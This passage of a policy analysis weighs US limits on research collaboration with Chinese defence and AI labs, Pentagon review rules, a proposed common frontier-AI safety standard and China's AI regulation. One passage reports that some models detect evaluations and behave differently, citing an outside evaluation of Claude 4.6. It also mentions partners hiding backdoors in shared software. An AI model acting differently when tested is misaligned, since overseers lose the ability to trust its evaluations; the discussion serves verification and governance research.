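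The jamming grant shows that the Chinese partners had a military purpose, but not that anything from the paper went into a Chinese radar. The study was not designed to assess particular technical advances.

Some scientists say that the United States learns from these partnerships what Chinese defence researchers are doing and who the important people are. Stoff and colleagues dismiss this because nobody has demonstrated it, but they do not demonstrate what the Chinese side gained either. They could fairly answer that a defence laboratory can classify whatever it does next, so public evidence of a gain will seldom exist. If so, their argument has to rest on the laboratory's purpose rather than on what it gained.

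They also reply to the objection that a ban is pointless because scientists publish their results anyway. If reading papers were enough, they argue, China would not need to send hundreds of thousands of students abroad or run hundreds of programmes to recruit foreign experts. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since students also go abroad for degrees and careers. Their reply about early-stage research is better, because by the time a military use becomes obvious, a partner involved from the start already knows how the work was done, and it is too late to protect that knowledge.

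Much of the federally funded work comes from the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, which had authors on 56 of the 313 papers. One professor there wrote 42 papers with the powder metallurgy laboratory using NSF or Army funding, in a partnership that seems to have begun before 2010. Stoff and colleagues had to infer that laboratory's defence status. An agency that looked closely at its own grantees could have found this partnership without a new law.

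Stoff and colleagues doubt that agencies or universities will look. Six of the 11 universities in the SECURE Center, which the NSF funds to improve research security across the country, each published at least ten papers with defence laboratories, though some of that may reflect their size. Stoff and colleagues also expected years of official warnings and compulsory training to reduce the number of joint papers in 2024 and 2025, but they found only a modest drop in 2024 and a similar pace in early 2025. Strider likewise reports a modest decline since 2019. Stoff and colleagues acknowledge that papers can appear years after the research, so some of these may come from partnerships that have since ended.

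### *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*

The human rights premise draws on *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, which Strategy Risks released in December 2025. The Human Rights Foundation paid for the report through a programme to expose the use of AI for repression, as the foundation discloses in its press release, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025).

Strategy Risks searched publications, grant records and institutional documents for Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). The two labs published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025). Those co-authors came from several countries, so the 3,000 figure does not cover American collaborations alone.

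Zhejiang Lab received $1.25 billion from the provincial government between 2021 and 2023. Strategy Risks says the lab partners with six PLA institutes. The lab also works with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company. CETC built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang that combines data from phones, checkpoints and cameras and flags people for detention.

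Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a state university, set up SAIRI in 2018. The institute works on computer vision, tracking and imaging. Strategy Risks says that Lu Jun, a senior CETC scientist, has run it since 2020, but a Fudan University page lists Song Haitao as the institute's dean and president. Lu and Song may hold different posts. The CETC connection matters more if Lu directs the research than if Lu's role is largely ceremonial.

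SAIRI's partners include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security that handles technical surveillance and digital forensics. In 2023 SAIRI helped develop an AI system for shooting training, and in 2024 it signed contracts with iFlytek and SenseTime. If these details are right, they are better evidence of police and military ties than any list of joint papers.

The funding acknowledgements are few compared with the number of papers. Strategy Risks found that SAIRI's papers acknowledged the NSF 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. The Spectator Australia reports that all the papers Strategy Risks studied acknowledged the NSF a total of 106 times. Even if each acknowledgement came from a different paper with an overseas co-author, that would be less than 4 percent of the 3,000 such papers.

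As in the study of defence laboratories, the grants went to the Western partners. Strategy Risks regards this as a loophole, because a Chinese lab that receives no money still gains knowledge and co-authorship, yet the university may never vet it.

The British public funder UK Research and Innovation gave $13 million to CAMERA 2.0, a University of Bath programme that named Zhejiang Lab as an international partner. The Human Rights Foundation says the project focused on gait recognition, but CAMERA's full name, the Centre for the Analysis of Motion, Entertainment Research and Applications, suggests broader work. The $13 million is again the value of the whole programme.

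The Human Rights Foundation warns that the collaborations "risk enabling" abuses, while Strategy Risks claims, in a press release that Fox News quoted, that they have already "facilitated human rights abuses". To support that claim, Strategy Risks would need evidence that a method from a joint paper went into a system the police used. The joint papers it cites do not provide that evidence.

Strategy Risks also reviewed about 30 AI ethics centres. Only two, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. NTD mentions a third, the AI Now Institute, whose statement dates from 2019. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation told Fox News that financial ties often keep such centres quiet.

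The centres' silence about China is weak evidence that they treat it differently from other countries. Some may seldom condemn any government, and counting their statements about other countries would help to test this. The list of silent institutions also includes MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which is mainly a computer science research laboratory and has no special duty to comment on ethics.

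### Two tracking papers

Strategy Risks cites two tracking systems, AlphaTracker and QDTrack, as examples of surveillance technology that Western universities developed with SAIRI. The papers only partly support this description.

In its press release, the Human Rights Foundation says that AlphaTracker can recognise identities and continuously monitor "individuals in crowded or obscured settings", but does not mention that the individuals are mice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built the system, described in *AlphaTracker* (2023), so that neuroscientists could study social behaviour with cheap webcams. The software finds each mouse in a video frame, marks its snout, ears and the base of its tail, and then works out which mouse is which in the next frame.

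"Identity" here refers to that last step. Laboratory mice look almost the same, so the software tells them apart by position. It compares the positions of each mouse's body and body parts in one frame with those in the next, and matches the ones that overlap most. This method can distinguish two mice in a cage, but it cannot find a particular person in a crowd or connect a face to a name.

Chen and colleagues report limitations that do not match the press release well. Accuracy can fall when one animal hides another or leaves the picture, and users may have to correct the mistakes by hand. The system is designed for mice filmed from above, and adapting it to other animals or environments takes expert work. With the default settings, it took about two hours to process a seven-minute video.

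The concern still has some basis. Chen and colleagues say that the part of the software that groups behaviours could, with proper training, work on marmosets, fish and humans. But they built the part that tracks mice by adapting AlphaPose, an existing program for tracking people.

*QDTrack* (Fischer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is a much better example. It describes a general method for following many objects, including people, through a video. During training, the software compares hundreds of regions that probably contain objects across two nearby frames. It learns to give similar numerical descriptions to regions that show the same object and different ones to the rest. In use, it links each object to the earlier one with the closest description, after checking that the match works in both directions.

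Because the method relies on appearance, it can handle jerky cameras and unpredictable movement, which confuse trackers that predict an object's next position. Fischer and colleagues tested it on public video datasets, including driving scenes, and list safety monitoring, autonomous driving and video analytics among the uses of such tracking. Strategy Risks is right that following people through video is a core function of mass surveillance, although a police force would need other software to identify them.

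The larger problem is that neither paper lists SAIRI among its authors' institutions, although NTD and The Spectator Australia both report that Strategy Risks attributed the two systems to it. Both papers list the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a separate organisation with a similar name, which MERICS's *Profile* describes as important in Chinese AI safety. The AlphaTracker paper also lists Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which founded SAIRI. An earlier version of the other paper, *Quasi-Dense Similarity Learning for Multiple Object Tracking* (Pang, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), lists Zhejiang University and no Shanghai laboratory.

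Unless an author had a post at SAIRI that is not listed in the papers, Strategy Risks seems to have confused the two Shanghai organisations, and its count of SAIRI's funding acknowledgements may contain the same mistake. This would not necessarily affect the figures for Zhejiang Lab. A ban on all state-linked labs might well cover the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory too, but the evidence about Lu Jun and the police ministry concerns SAIRI.

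Strategy Risks says the danger comes from a lab's ties to the security state, however scientists describe a project. By that reasoning, the laboratory AlphaTracker's authors worked for matters far more than the software's use in tracking mice.

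## The case for open research with review of each project

Most American research organisations that took a public position on the SAFE Research Act opposed it. They think officials should judge the project as well as the partner, and refuse or restrict joint work only where they find a specific risk. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents 69 leading research universities, and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) made this case to Congress in October 2025. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a non-profit that speaks for Asian American scientists, wrote to Congress two days later.

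Two Stanford physicists, Peter Michelson and Steven Kivelson, then organised an open letter. More than 750 scholars at 210 institutions signed it, including several Nobel laureates, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025). Scientific publishers also objected in November.

### Published science and private know-how

Fundamental research is normally published, so a Chinese laboratory can read the results whether or not it helped produce them. AAU and APLU (2025) cite the Pentagon's own guidance to support this argument. In it, officials wrote that the benefits of open research "greatly outweigh any security benefit" from controls on fundamental research. Kivelson made a similar point about Stanford in *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The university forbids classified research and most proprietary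 research on campus, and its scientists publish what they find.

The publishers' associations, AAP and STM (2025), add that joint papers leave a public record of who worked with whom. Stoff and colleagues used that record to search for American papers co-written with Chinese defence laboratories. If scientists could lose their next grant over a joint paper, some might keep up the contact but leave their collaborators' names off the papers.

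But Kivelson's experience suggests that joint work passes on things that papers leave out. If it didn't, Americans could read the Chinese papers and would lose little under a ban. Kivelson, a theorist who studies quantum materials, says that Chinese researchers lead the world in many aspects of making and measuring them. Kivelson needs to understand the details of their experiments and wants to discuss them directly with the people who ran them.

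This objection does not defeat another argument from AAU and APLU, that the United States also learns from these partnerships, especially in critical technologies where China is already ahead, and that ending them would leave Americans unaware of what their competitors can do. If so, who gains more depends on the field and the laboratory, which is a good reason to review projects one at a time. The letter does not measure what either side has learned.

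### Affiliation and broad definitions

A large university can have both a weapons laboratory and a cancer clinic, so a scientist's employer is a crude guide to a project's risk. AAU and APLU give the example of a former student who returned to China because a US visa required it. Under the SAFE Research Act, an American professor who had supervised that student within the past five years could have lost a grant because of the student's new employer. This objection has little force when the partner is a defence laboratory, but much more when a rule treats a whole university as a single partner.

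Under the bill, an American university that kept even a language programme with a Chinese university strong in engineering could have put its Pentagon funding at risk. AAU and APLU say the bill would have covered every study-abroad programme, language programme and professional conference that an American university shared with a partner in one of the four countries. That goes somewhat beyond the text, because the bill's test of sensitive work would probably have exempted programmes with an unlisted music conservatory.

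Cancer research is the best example of harmless work cited by the bill's opponents. BioCentury reported that the bill would have barred the National Cancer Institute's tumour study with Chinese universities. But the institute's own scientists are government employees and may not need the kind of award the bill covered. An American university scientist doing the same work would have needed one, and would have faced the ban if the Chinese partners met the bill's criteria for it.

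AAP and STM also mention fusion energy and quantum computing. Quantum computing is a weaker example, because governments want it partly for breaking codes. The publishers also warn that the bill would have penalised scientists for citing foreign work, but citing someone would not have made that person a collaborator under the bill. Their concern about people who become co-authors because they shared a dataset is better founded, since one joint paper would have counted as collaboration.

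### Fear of penalties

The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) objected that the five-year look-back would punish scientists for contacts that were lawful, and perhaps encouraged, at the time. It also warned that a vague word such as "affiliation" leaves room for bias. If scientists cannot tell which contacts will count against them, their safest course is to avoid China altogether, even for work the rule would allow. Scientists of Chinese descent have more reason to worry than most, because they are more likely to have former classmates or teachers there.

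The Forum has some evidence that this fear exists. It cites a 2023 survey by Xie and colleagues in which 72 percent of 1,304 Chinese American researchers said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Many of those who felt unsafe blamed government investigations. The survey predates Moolenaar's bill, so it cannot show what effect the bill would have had, but it suggests how researchers might react to another broad rule. The Forum's statement on the bill's removal quoted a *Science* article about the "chilling effect" of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022.

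A ban based on published lists should cause less of this fear, because scientists can look up a partner's name. The argument is therefore stronger against the SAFE Research Act than against Moolenaar's 2026 bill, although the newer bill also leaves unclear who is "associated with" a listed organisation.

### The Pentagon's decision matrix

AAU and APLU offered the Defense Department's reviews as a model of a better system. In June 2023, the department released its *Policy for Risk-Based Security Reviews of Fundamental Research* to try to get its many branches to apply the same standards. The department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, publishes a decision matrix that lists what officials should look for.

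The review begins after a proposal is selected for a possible award. Officials check the lead scientist and other key team members against four factors. They can use the team's own disclosures, publications, CVs, university websites and social media posts. The table summarises the current version, from the Department of War (2026).

| Factor | What rules out an award | What requires mitigation, if it occurred in the past five years |
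|---|---|---|
| Foreign talent programmes | A key team member is taking part in a "malign" programme | A key team member took part in one, or has a co-author who does |
| Funding | Nothing under this factor | Money from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or from a "foreign entity of concern" |
| Patents | Nothing under this factor | Certain foreign patent filings on US-funded research, or a patent shared with someone at a listed organisation |
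| Restricted lists | The project involves joint research with a listed organisation or its employees, or funding for them | A post at a listed organisation, or a co-author who works at one |

Mitigation means reducing a risk so that the project can go ahead. Officials in the funding programme decide case by case what is needed. They might ask for extra security training or more frequent reports, tell a scientist to give up a foreign post, or have a team member replaced. Under the matrix, they should not reject a proposal merely because of a joint paper.

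Suppose the computer scientist from the earlier example, who published with two researchers at Zhejiang Lab in 2024, applies to the Air Force in 2027 for a project without them. If Zhejiang Lab is on none of the department's lists, the old paper needs no mitigation. If the lab is listed and her co-authors still work there, officials must require some mitigation, but they should not deny her the award because of the paper. If she instead wants the lab as a partner in the new project and it is listed, the Air Force cannot fund the project without a waiver. Under the SAFE Research Act, her application would probably have failed in all three cases.

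For the 1286 list, the assistant secretary for science and technology can grant a waiver for an individual award if it serves national security.

All four factors concern the scientists' connections rather than the subject of the research or its possible military use, although officials could presumably consider these when they choose a mitigation measure. The department reviews each project separately but still judges risk mostly by affiliation, which opponents of a ban regard as a poor guide.

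The matrix has also become more like a ban since AAU and APLU praised it. According to Emory University's *DoD 2025 Risk-Based Decision Matrix for Fundamental Research*, the previous version prohibited collaboration with institutions on the 1286 list, while a recent affiliation with an organisation on the Entity List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies called for a mitigation plan. The University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix* explains that the 2026 version raised the number of lists from four to 13 and prohibited the use of equipment from listed organisations. The matrix now prohibits joint research with any organisation on the 13 lists.

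The NSF's July plan takes the same approach. Moolenaar called it "commendable and commonsense" and urged every agency to follow the Pentagon and the NSF (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*).

### Unpublished skill and uneven reviews

Supporters of a ban reply that joint work passes on skills that never appear in a paper, and that grant conditions cannot prevent this. A scientist who files extra reports can still show a colleague how to run an experiment. Even some advocates of openness accept part of this argument. The Quincy Institute's *China's Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation* says Chinese leaders understand that advanced science needs such know-how to cross borders, and value cooperation mainly for what it adds to national goals. The institute, a Washington think tank that favours military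 restraint, still wants fundamental research to stay open, with "precise safeguards" for sensitive technology that has both civilian and military uses.

The best answer to the objection is that some skills are far more dangerous than others. Learning to clean up tumour data is unlikely to help a missile programme, while learning to process a heat-resistant alloy might. A reviewer who knew the field could allow the cancer study and refuse the work on alloys. To do this consistently, agencies would need expert reviewers and rules that made them ask about the technique, which the Pentagon's four factors do not do.

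Independent evidence supports the complaint that agencies review unevenly. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that NASA and the NSF had not documented how they reduce the risks they identify. It also found that five agencies, including the Defense Department, had not assessed whether their safeguards against discrimination were working. That finding is a problem for both sides. It supports the case for a simpler rule, but it also suggests that officials with a lot of discretion could treat Chinese American scientists unfairly under project reviews, as the Forum feared they would under a vague ban.

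Scientists may also hide their partners. The Select Committee on the CCP says its investigations found some attempts to obscure relationships or mislead federal officials. Moolenaar argues for a single standard based on US restricted lists. A list makes decisions more consistent once an agency knows who the partner is, but it does not help the agency find concealed partners, so a ban would need audits too.

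The Pentagon has tried to make its reviews more consistent. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced a shared database of risk reviews, standard reporting of foreign support and more training for staff. Under the same January 2026 memo, officials must check every award with mitigation measures and at least a quarter of the others each year, AIP's *The Week of Jan. 12* reported. These checks could reveal whether scientists keep to the conditions, which a review before the award cannot.

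The Pentagon's recent audits ended more than 80 collaborations, which casts some doubt on the claim by AAU and APLU that the existing safeguards "are working". The Pentagon says the audits covered ties to organisations on the 1286 list and to rebranded Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-funded cultural centres. Either many unsuitable partnerships had survived the earlier safeguards, or the Pentagon pushed universities into ending some harmless ones. The number of collaborations ended is not enough to tell which, but the audits do show that the Pentagon could act without the SAFE Research Act.

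Project reviews also require staff. AAU and APLU argued against the bill's large new disclosure requirements by warning that agencies were losing their research security staff. Those losses would probably do more damage to careful project reviews than to a list-based ban, because checking a name against a list takes less expertise than judging an experiment.

### The restrictions its supporters accept

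AAU and APLU acknowledge that national security requires banning some collaborations. Their *Joint AAU-APLU FY26 NDAA Conference Letter* asked Congress to extend the limit on Pentagon funding tied to the 1286 list. Agarwal's *House Passes FY26 NDAA*, written for AAU, notes that Congress did so. The Pentagon applies the limit to joint research as well as to support from a listed institution, so the universities may have endorsed a narrower rule than the one they got.

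The list can also grow. In August, China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had added some of China's most prominent universities to a research security list, apparently the 1286 list. Such additions could extend a limit that once covered a few problem institutions to much of Chinese science without a new vote in Congress.

The two associations also support the disclosure rules in the 2021 presidential memorandum and the CHIPS and Science Act, including the requirement to report to the NSF gifts and contracts worth more than $50,000 from countries of concern. The Asian American Scholar Forum supports the memorandum too. According to AAU, universities already follow export controls, screen visitors and purchases against restricted lists, and meet regularly with local FBI offices.

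Their support for disclosure has limits. In comments on the White House budget office's proposed grants rule, AAU (2026) accepted that a university's record of reporting foreign gifts is a legitimate security concern, but asked for objective standards and a chance to respond before an agency withholds money. AAU also opposes the DETERRENT Act, a bill to expand foreign gift reporting. RealClearEducation's *America Must Continue Leading the World in Science* (2026) gives AAU's example of a professor who would have to report travel costs paid by an Israeli medical school.

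Other opponents accept fewer restrictions. Kivelson wants protection against theft and cyberattacks, but calls security "a nonissue" for the research done at most American universities. The Seismological Society of America's *Oppose Restrictive Research Collaboration Language* (2025) objects to the SAFE Research Act and also to Section 220C, the Senate's version of the 1286-list limit, which AAU and APLU wanted to keep.

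AAU and APLU reject penalties for past joint papers and bans that would make a university give up unrelated contracts, such as those for history programmes or earthquake data. They also opposed a proposal to make universities monitor where defence researchers work for three years after leaving, and suggested an exit briefing instead.

The universities and Moolenaar therefore agree that the government should refuse to fund some partnerships, and that lists can help identify them. They disagree most clearly about harmless projects at listed institutions. For example, Moolenaar's 2026 bill would prohibit an American cancer researcher from working under a federal award with a hospital that belongs to a listed university, unless an agency head granted a waiver. A review of the project itself would let officials approve the work based on what the two sides planned to study and share.

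## The case for one safety standard for every developer

Some safety researchers and policy analysts think that whether a laboratory checks its own AI models for dangerous abilities matters more than who owns the laboratory. Neither a ban on listed partners nor a review of each project depends on whether the laboratory does these checks. On this third view, one standard should apply to every developer of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The developer should test the model, publish the results and answer to someone outside the laboratory who can stop it.

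Suppose the standard required developers to test whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. OpenAI, DeepSeek and the government-supported Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory would all have to run the test. A developer's ties to a state would matter only if they made its results less believable or made it harder to stop.

People who take this view also want Chinese and American scientists to keep working together on AI safety, even if their governments cut other joint research. They reason that a model that helps terrorists, or that its developers can no longer control, could hurt people in both countries. Someone could accept this and still refuse to fund work with a missile laboratory, because a safety standard deals with accidents and misuse, while the worry about Xidian's radar laboratory is that its technology will work as the Chinese military intends.

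### Who supports it

Few people hold the whole position, and scientists have mostly backed shared research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei. Its steering committee included Yoshua Bengio of the Canadian institute Mila, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory.

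Casper and colleagues call research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest", at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property. They compare it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information. Their paper does not cover policy, so the contributors did not endorse a binding standard or oppose funding bans. But a ban could affect their future work, because under the NSF's plan an American scientist could not use a grant to write a paper with a colleague from Huawei, which is on the Entity List.

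Unofficial dialogues, in which experts from rival countries meet without representing their governments, have produced a more specific proposal. Western and Chinese academics at a meeting in Venice suggested research on verification, or ways to check what a developer says about its AI, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

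The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closer to describing a common standard. Its lead researchers, from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge, call for safety tests that give comparable results in different countries, and for ways to check over time whether developers keep their commitments. They assessed 24 countries and found most weak on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. They did not examine military AI, so their proposals offer little help with defence laboratories.

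Policy analysts have suggested how a deal might begin. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe talks at July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Graylin, who is affiliated with the Asia Society, a US non-profit, recommends a shared vocabulary for AI incidents and a set of safety tests that both countries recognise. Graylin's model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet governments signed to prevent clashes between their navies while they remained adversaries. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai favoured an international standard for safety testing, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. The report does not name them, so their support is weak evidence of what Beijing would sign.

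The two governments have agreed on much less. Trump and Xi decided in September to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging practices does not oblige anyone to adopt them. At a summit in Shenzhen nine days later, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

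A common standard would probably require Chinese developers to do more than they do now. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that Chinese labs acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically, although the Shanghai laboratory's methods were moving closer to American and British ones.

The two countries would also have to agree on what "safety" means. Graylin's contacts said that Chinese regulators mostly use the word for security and control of information, including politically sensitive content. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, to gain little support in Beijing. Proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons might gain more. Triolo,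 Graylin's co-author, saw more change, and quotes a leading safety researcher who said that Xi's remarks on safety at the conference "could have been written by me". Sceptics fear that a joint standard would lend respectability to Chinese censorship, but a standard limited to dangerous capabilities would largely avoid that problem.

### Beijing's view of American restrictions

The Chinese government argues that the United States uses security as an excuse to contain Chinese technology. In October 2026 Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry said the companies provide safe services and obey the laws of the countries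 where they operate. Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson had objected to "technological blockades" in AI in July.

Safety researchers who want a common standard need not agree with China's Commerce Ministry. They want developers to prove that their models are safe, whereas the ministry said Chinese AI is safe but offered no test results or outside inspections. It did urge Washington to make good use of the two governments' AI dialogue.

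People whom Graylin met in Shanghai linked the complaint to safety, saying that American limits on chip exports leave Chinese labs short of computing power, so they test less thoroughly. This is plausible because thorough tests of a large model take a lot of computing power. But Graylin also found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules rather than as a research priority, so they might use any extra chips to train larger models. The United States kept chip controls out of its September proposal for an incident alert system, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

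Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were also considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, Graylin notes. Leaders of Chinese labs, however, said they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing models openly.

### Which safety research rivals could share

Someone who wants to protect joint safety research from a funding ban has to say which research is safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues tried to do so in their paper for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The 22 authors, who include Bengio and Robert Trager of Oxford, all list Western institutions. They suggest weighing a proposed area of cooperation against four risks:

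- The work could advance the most capable AI in the world, including its harmful uses.
- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It could reveal other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks.
- It could give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The risks have no scores or cut-off, so officials would still have to use judgement. The table applies the risks to two projects, based on what Bucknall and colleagues say about each type of work. In the first, Chinese and American researchers agree on what counts as an AI incident and what a report should contain. In the second, they jointly test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

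| Risk | A common standard for incident reports | Joint tests of cyberattack ability |
|---|---|---|
| Advances AI everywhere | Very low, because the researchers write down what they already know | Low, though developers may train models to do well on the test |
| Helps the rival more | Very low, if both sides already share the knowledge | High, if testers share ways to get the best performance out of a model |
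| Reveals other secrets | Low, if the standard leaves out sensitive details | High, because realistic tests may draw on knowledge of attack methods and defences |
| Lets a partner do damage | Low, though a country could push for wording that suits its own companies | High, if testers get special access to models or test systems |

The second row needs some explanation. A tester who wants to know the most harm a model could do must find the instructions that bring out its full ability. For instance, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into products. A laboratory that shared a similar discovery during a joint test could immediately make its partner's models more capable.

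Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and shared protocols, such as the incident standard, is better suited to cooperation between rivals than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure, but they do not rule out the other two. Some evaluations, such as tests for false or biased answers, reveal few secrets.

If the partner were on a US list, the planned bans would stop an American scientist from using a federal grant for either project, although Moolenaar's 2026 bill might allow a waiver for the incident standard. A reviewer could use the four risks to supplement the Pentagon's matrix, which covers affiliations rather than the research.

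The analysis is a limited guide to spending. Bucknall and colleagues do not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so a project might pass all four checks and still not be worth funding. They also assess each area as planned, while supporters of a ban worry about what scientists tell one another once they work together.

Graylin thought Chinese officials would be most receptive to work on cyber, biological and chemical misuse, but detailed tests of AI models' abilities in these areas are among the riskiest to share. The governments could agree on which abilities are unacceptable and let each country test for them in private, but each would then have to trust the other's results.

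### Checking compliance

A common standard does little good if one side can ignore it without being caught. A Chinese lab could claim to have run a test that it had skipped, or run an easy version. If American developers delayed their models to meet the standard and Chinese developers did not, the Americans would be at a disadvantage and everyone would still face the danger. China has the same problem with American labs, which also use powerful models internally before releasing them.

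Supporters of a common standard can reply that testing a released model doesn't require trusting its developer. Outsiders in Washington or London can run the same tests on an open-weight model. They can even retrain it to see what it would do without its safeguards, as some have already done with Chinese models. Graylin argues that tests recognised by both countries would improve on the present situation "without requiring trust".

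Outside testing works well for open-weight models, but it covers only part of the standard. It can reveal that a model is dangerous, but not whether its developer knew beforehand or whether a regulator could have stopped the release. If a company offers its model only through a website, outsiders can prompt the model but cannot examine how it works internally. Triolo points out that a proper evaluation also requires access to earlier versions of the model and data on its internal workings.

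Outsiders already cannot test internal or military models, and they could test even less if Beijing restricted foreign access to its best models. Trump and Xi agreed in November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but neither country can check this by downloading a model.

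Even with full access, testers may get misleading results, because some models can detect tests and behave differently during them. Casper and colleagues cite Apollo Research's outside evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 as an example. The model's output mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developers' intentions.

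Verification research aims to solve the problem of unreleased models. A device in a data centre might one day prove how much computing power a lab used to train a model without revealing anything else about it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

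No such system is ready for AI. Methods for checking computing use are at an early stage, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and existing methods of mathematically proving that software is safe are inadequate for language models. Inspectors could also learn about a data centre's security while checking its chips. A partner that helped design the device could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to cheat, though the developers could publish the design and pay people to find flaws.

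The lack of reliable checks is therefore a strong objection to relying on a common standard now, but it is also a reason to continue verification research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists such research among the early steps towards a deal between the two countries. One reason to do some of it jointly is that officials in each country are unlikely to trust a device that only the other country designed.

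### Safety methods that improve capability

Another objection is that safety research can make AI more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also much more useful. An American scientist who helped a Chinese lab improve the method could be helping it build a better product or a better military assistant.

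One reply is to choose research that has little effect on capability, such as work on incident standards or on devices that measure computing use. This avoids the objection but excludes much of the research on alignment, which is the study of how to make a powerful model behave as people intend.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further and argues that countries should share solutions to alignment, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. The precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

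Those early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon designs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that countries could share more complex nuclear safety technology only through close technical cooperation and deep trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Alignment methods seem closer to the complex technology, since they often change how developers train the model.

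However, an American lab can publish an alignment method and Chinese developers can adopt it without a joint project. The case for exempting joint work from a funding ban is therefore weaker for alignment methods than for verification tools, which each country has to trust.

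## What does China require of AI developers?

China has no general AI law. It regulates developers through narrower rules, most of which apply only when a company offers a service to the public. Before opening a chatbot to Chinese users, a provider must show officials that the model rarely produces content that is illegal in China. The rules do not distinguish between private companies and state institutes. No binding rule requires developers to test whether a model could resist human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

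### The regulators and their powers

The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech. It decides which AI services may open to the public, and it can inspect them, order changes and suspend them. Its main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which it issued with six other bodies, including the ministries for industry, science and public security.

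The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology both promotes and helps regulate the AI industry, and its research institutes write standards and test models. The science ministry is responsible for ethics review. Police investigate crimes that involve AI, and courts can order a company to pay compensation.

Under the 2023 measures, inspectors can make a provider explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how its algorithms work. Inspectors must keep business secrets confidential, so the public may never hear much of what they learn.

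The penalties are milder than the CAC first proposed. Regulators dropped fines and the termination of services from the draft, according to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The final version instead applies the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

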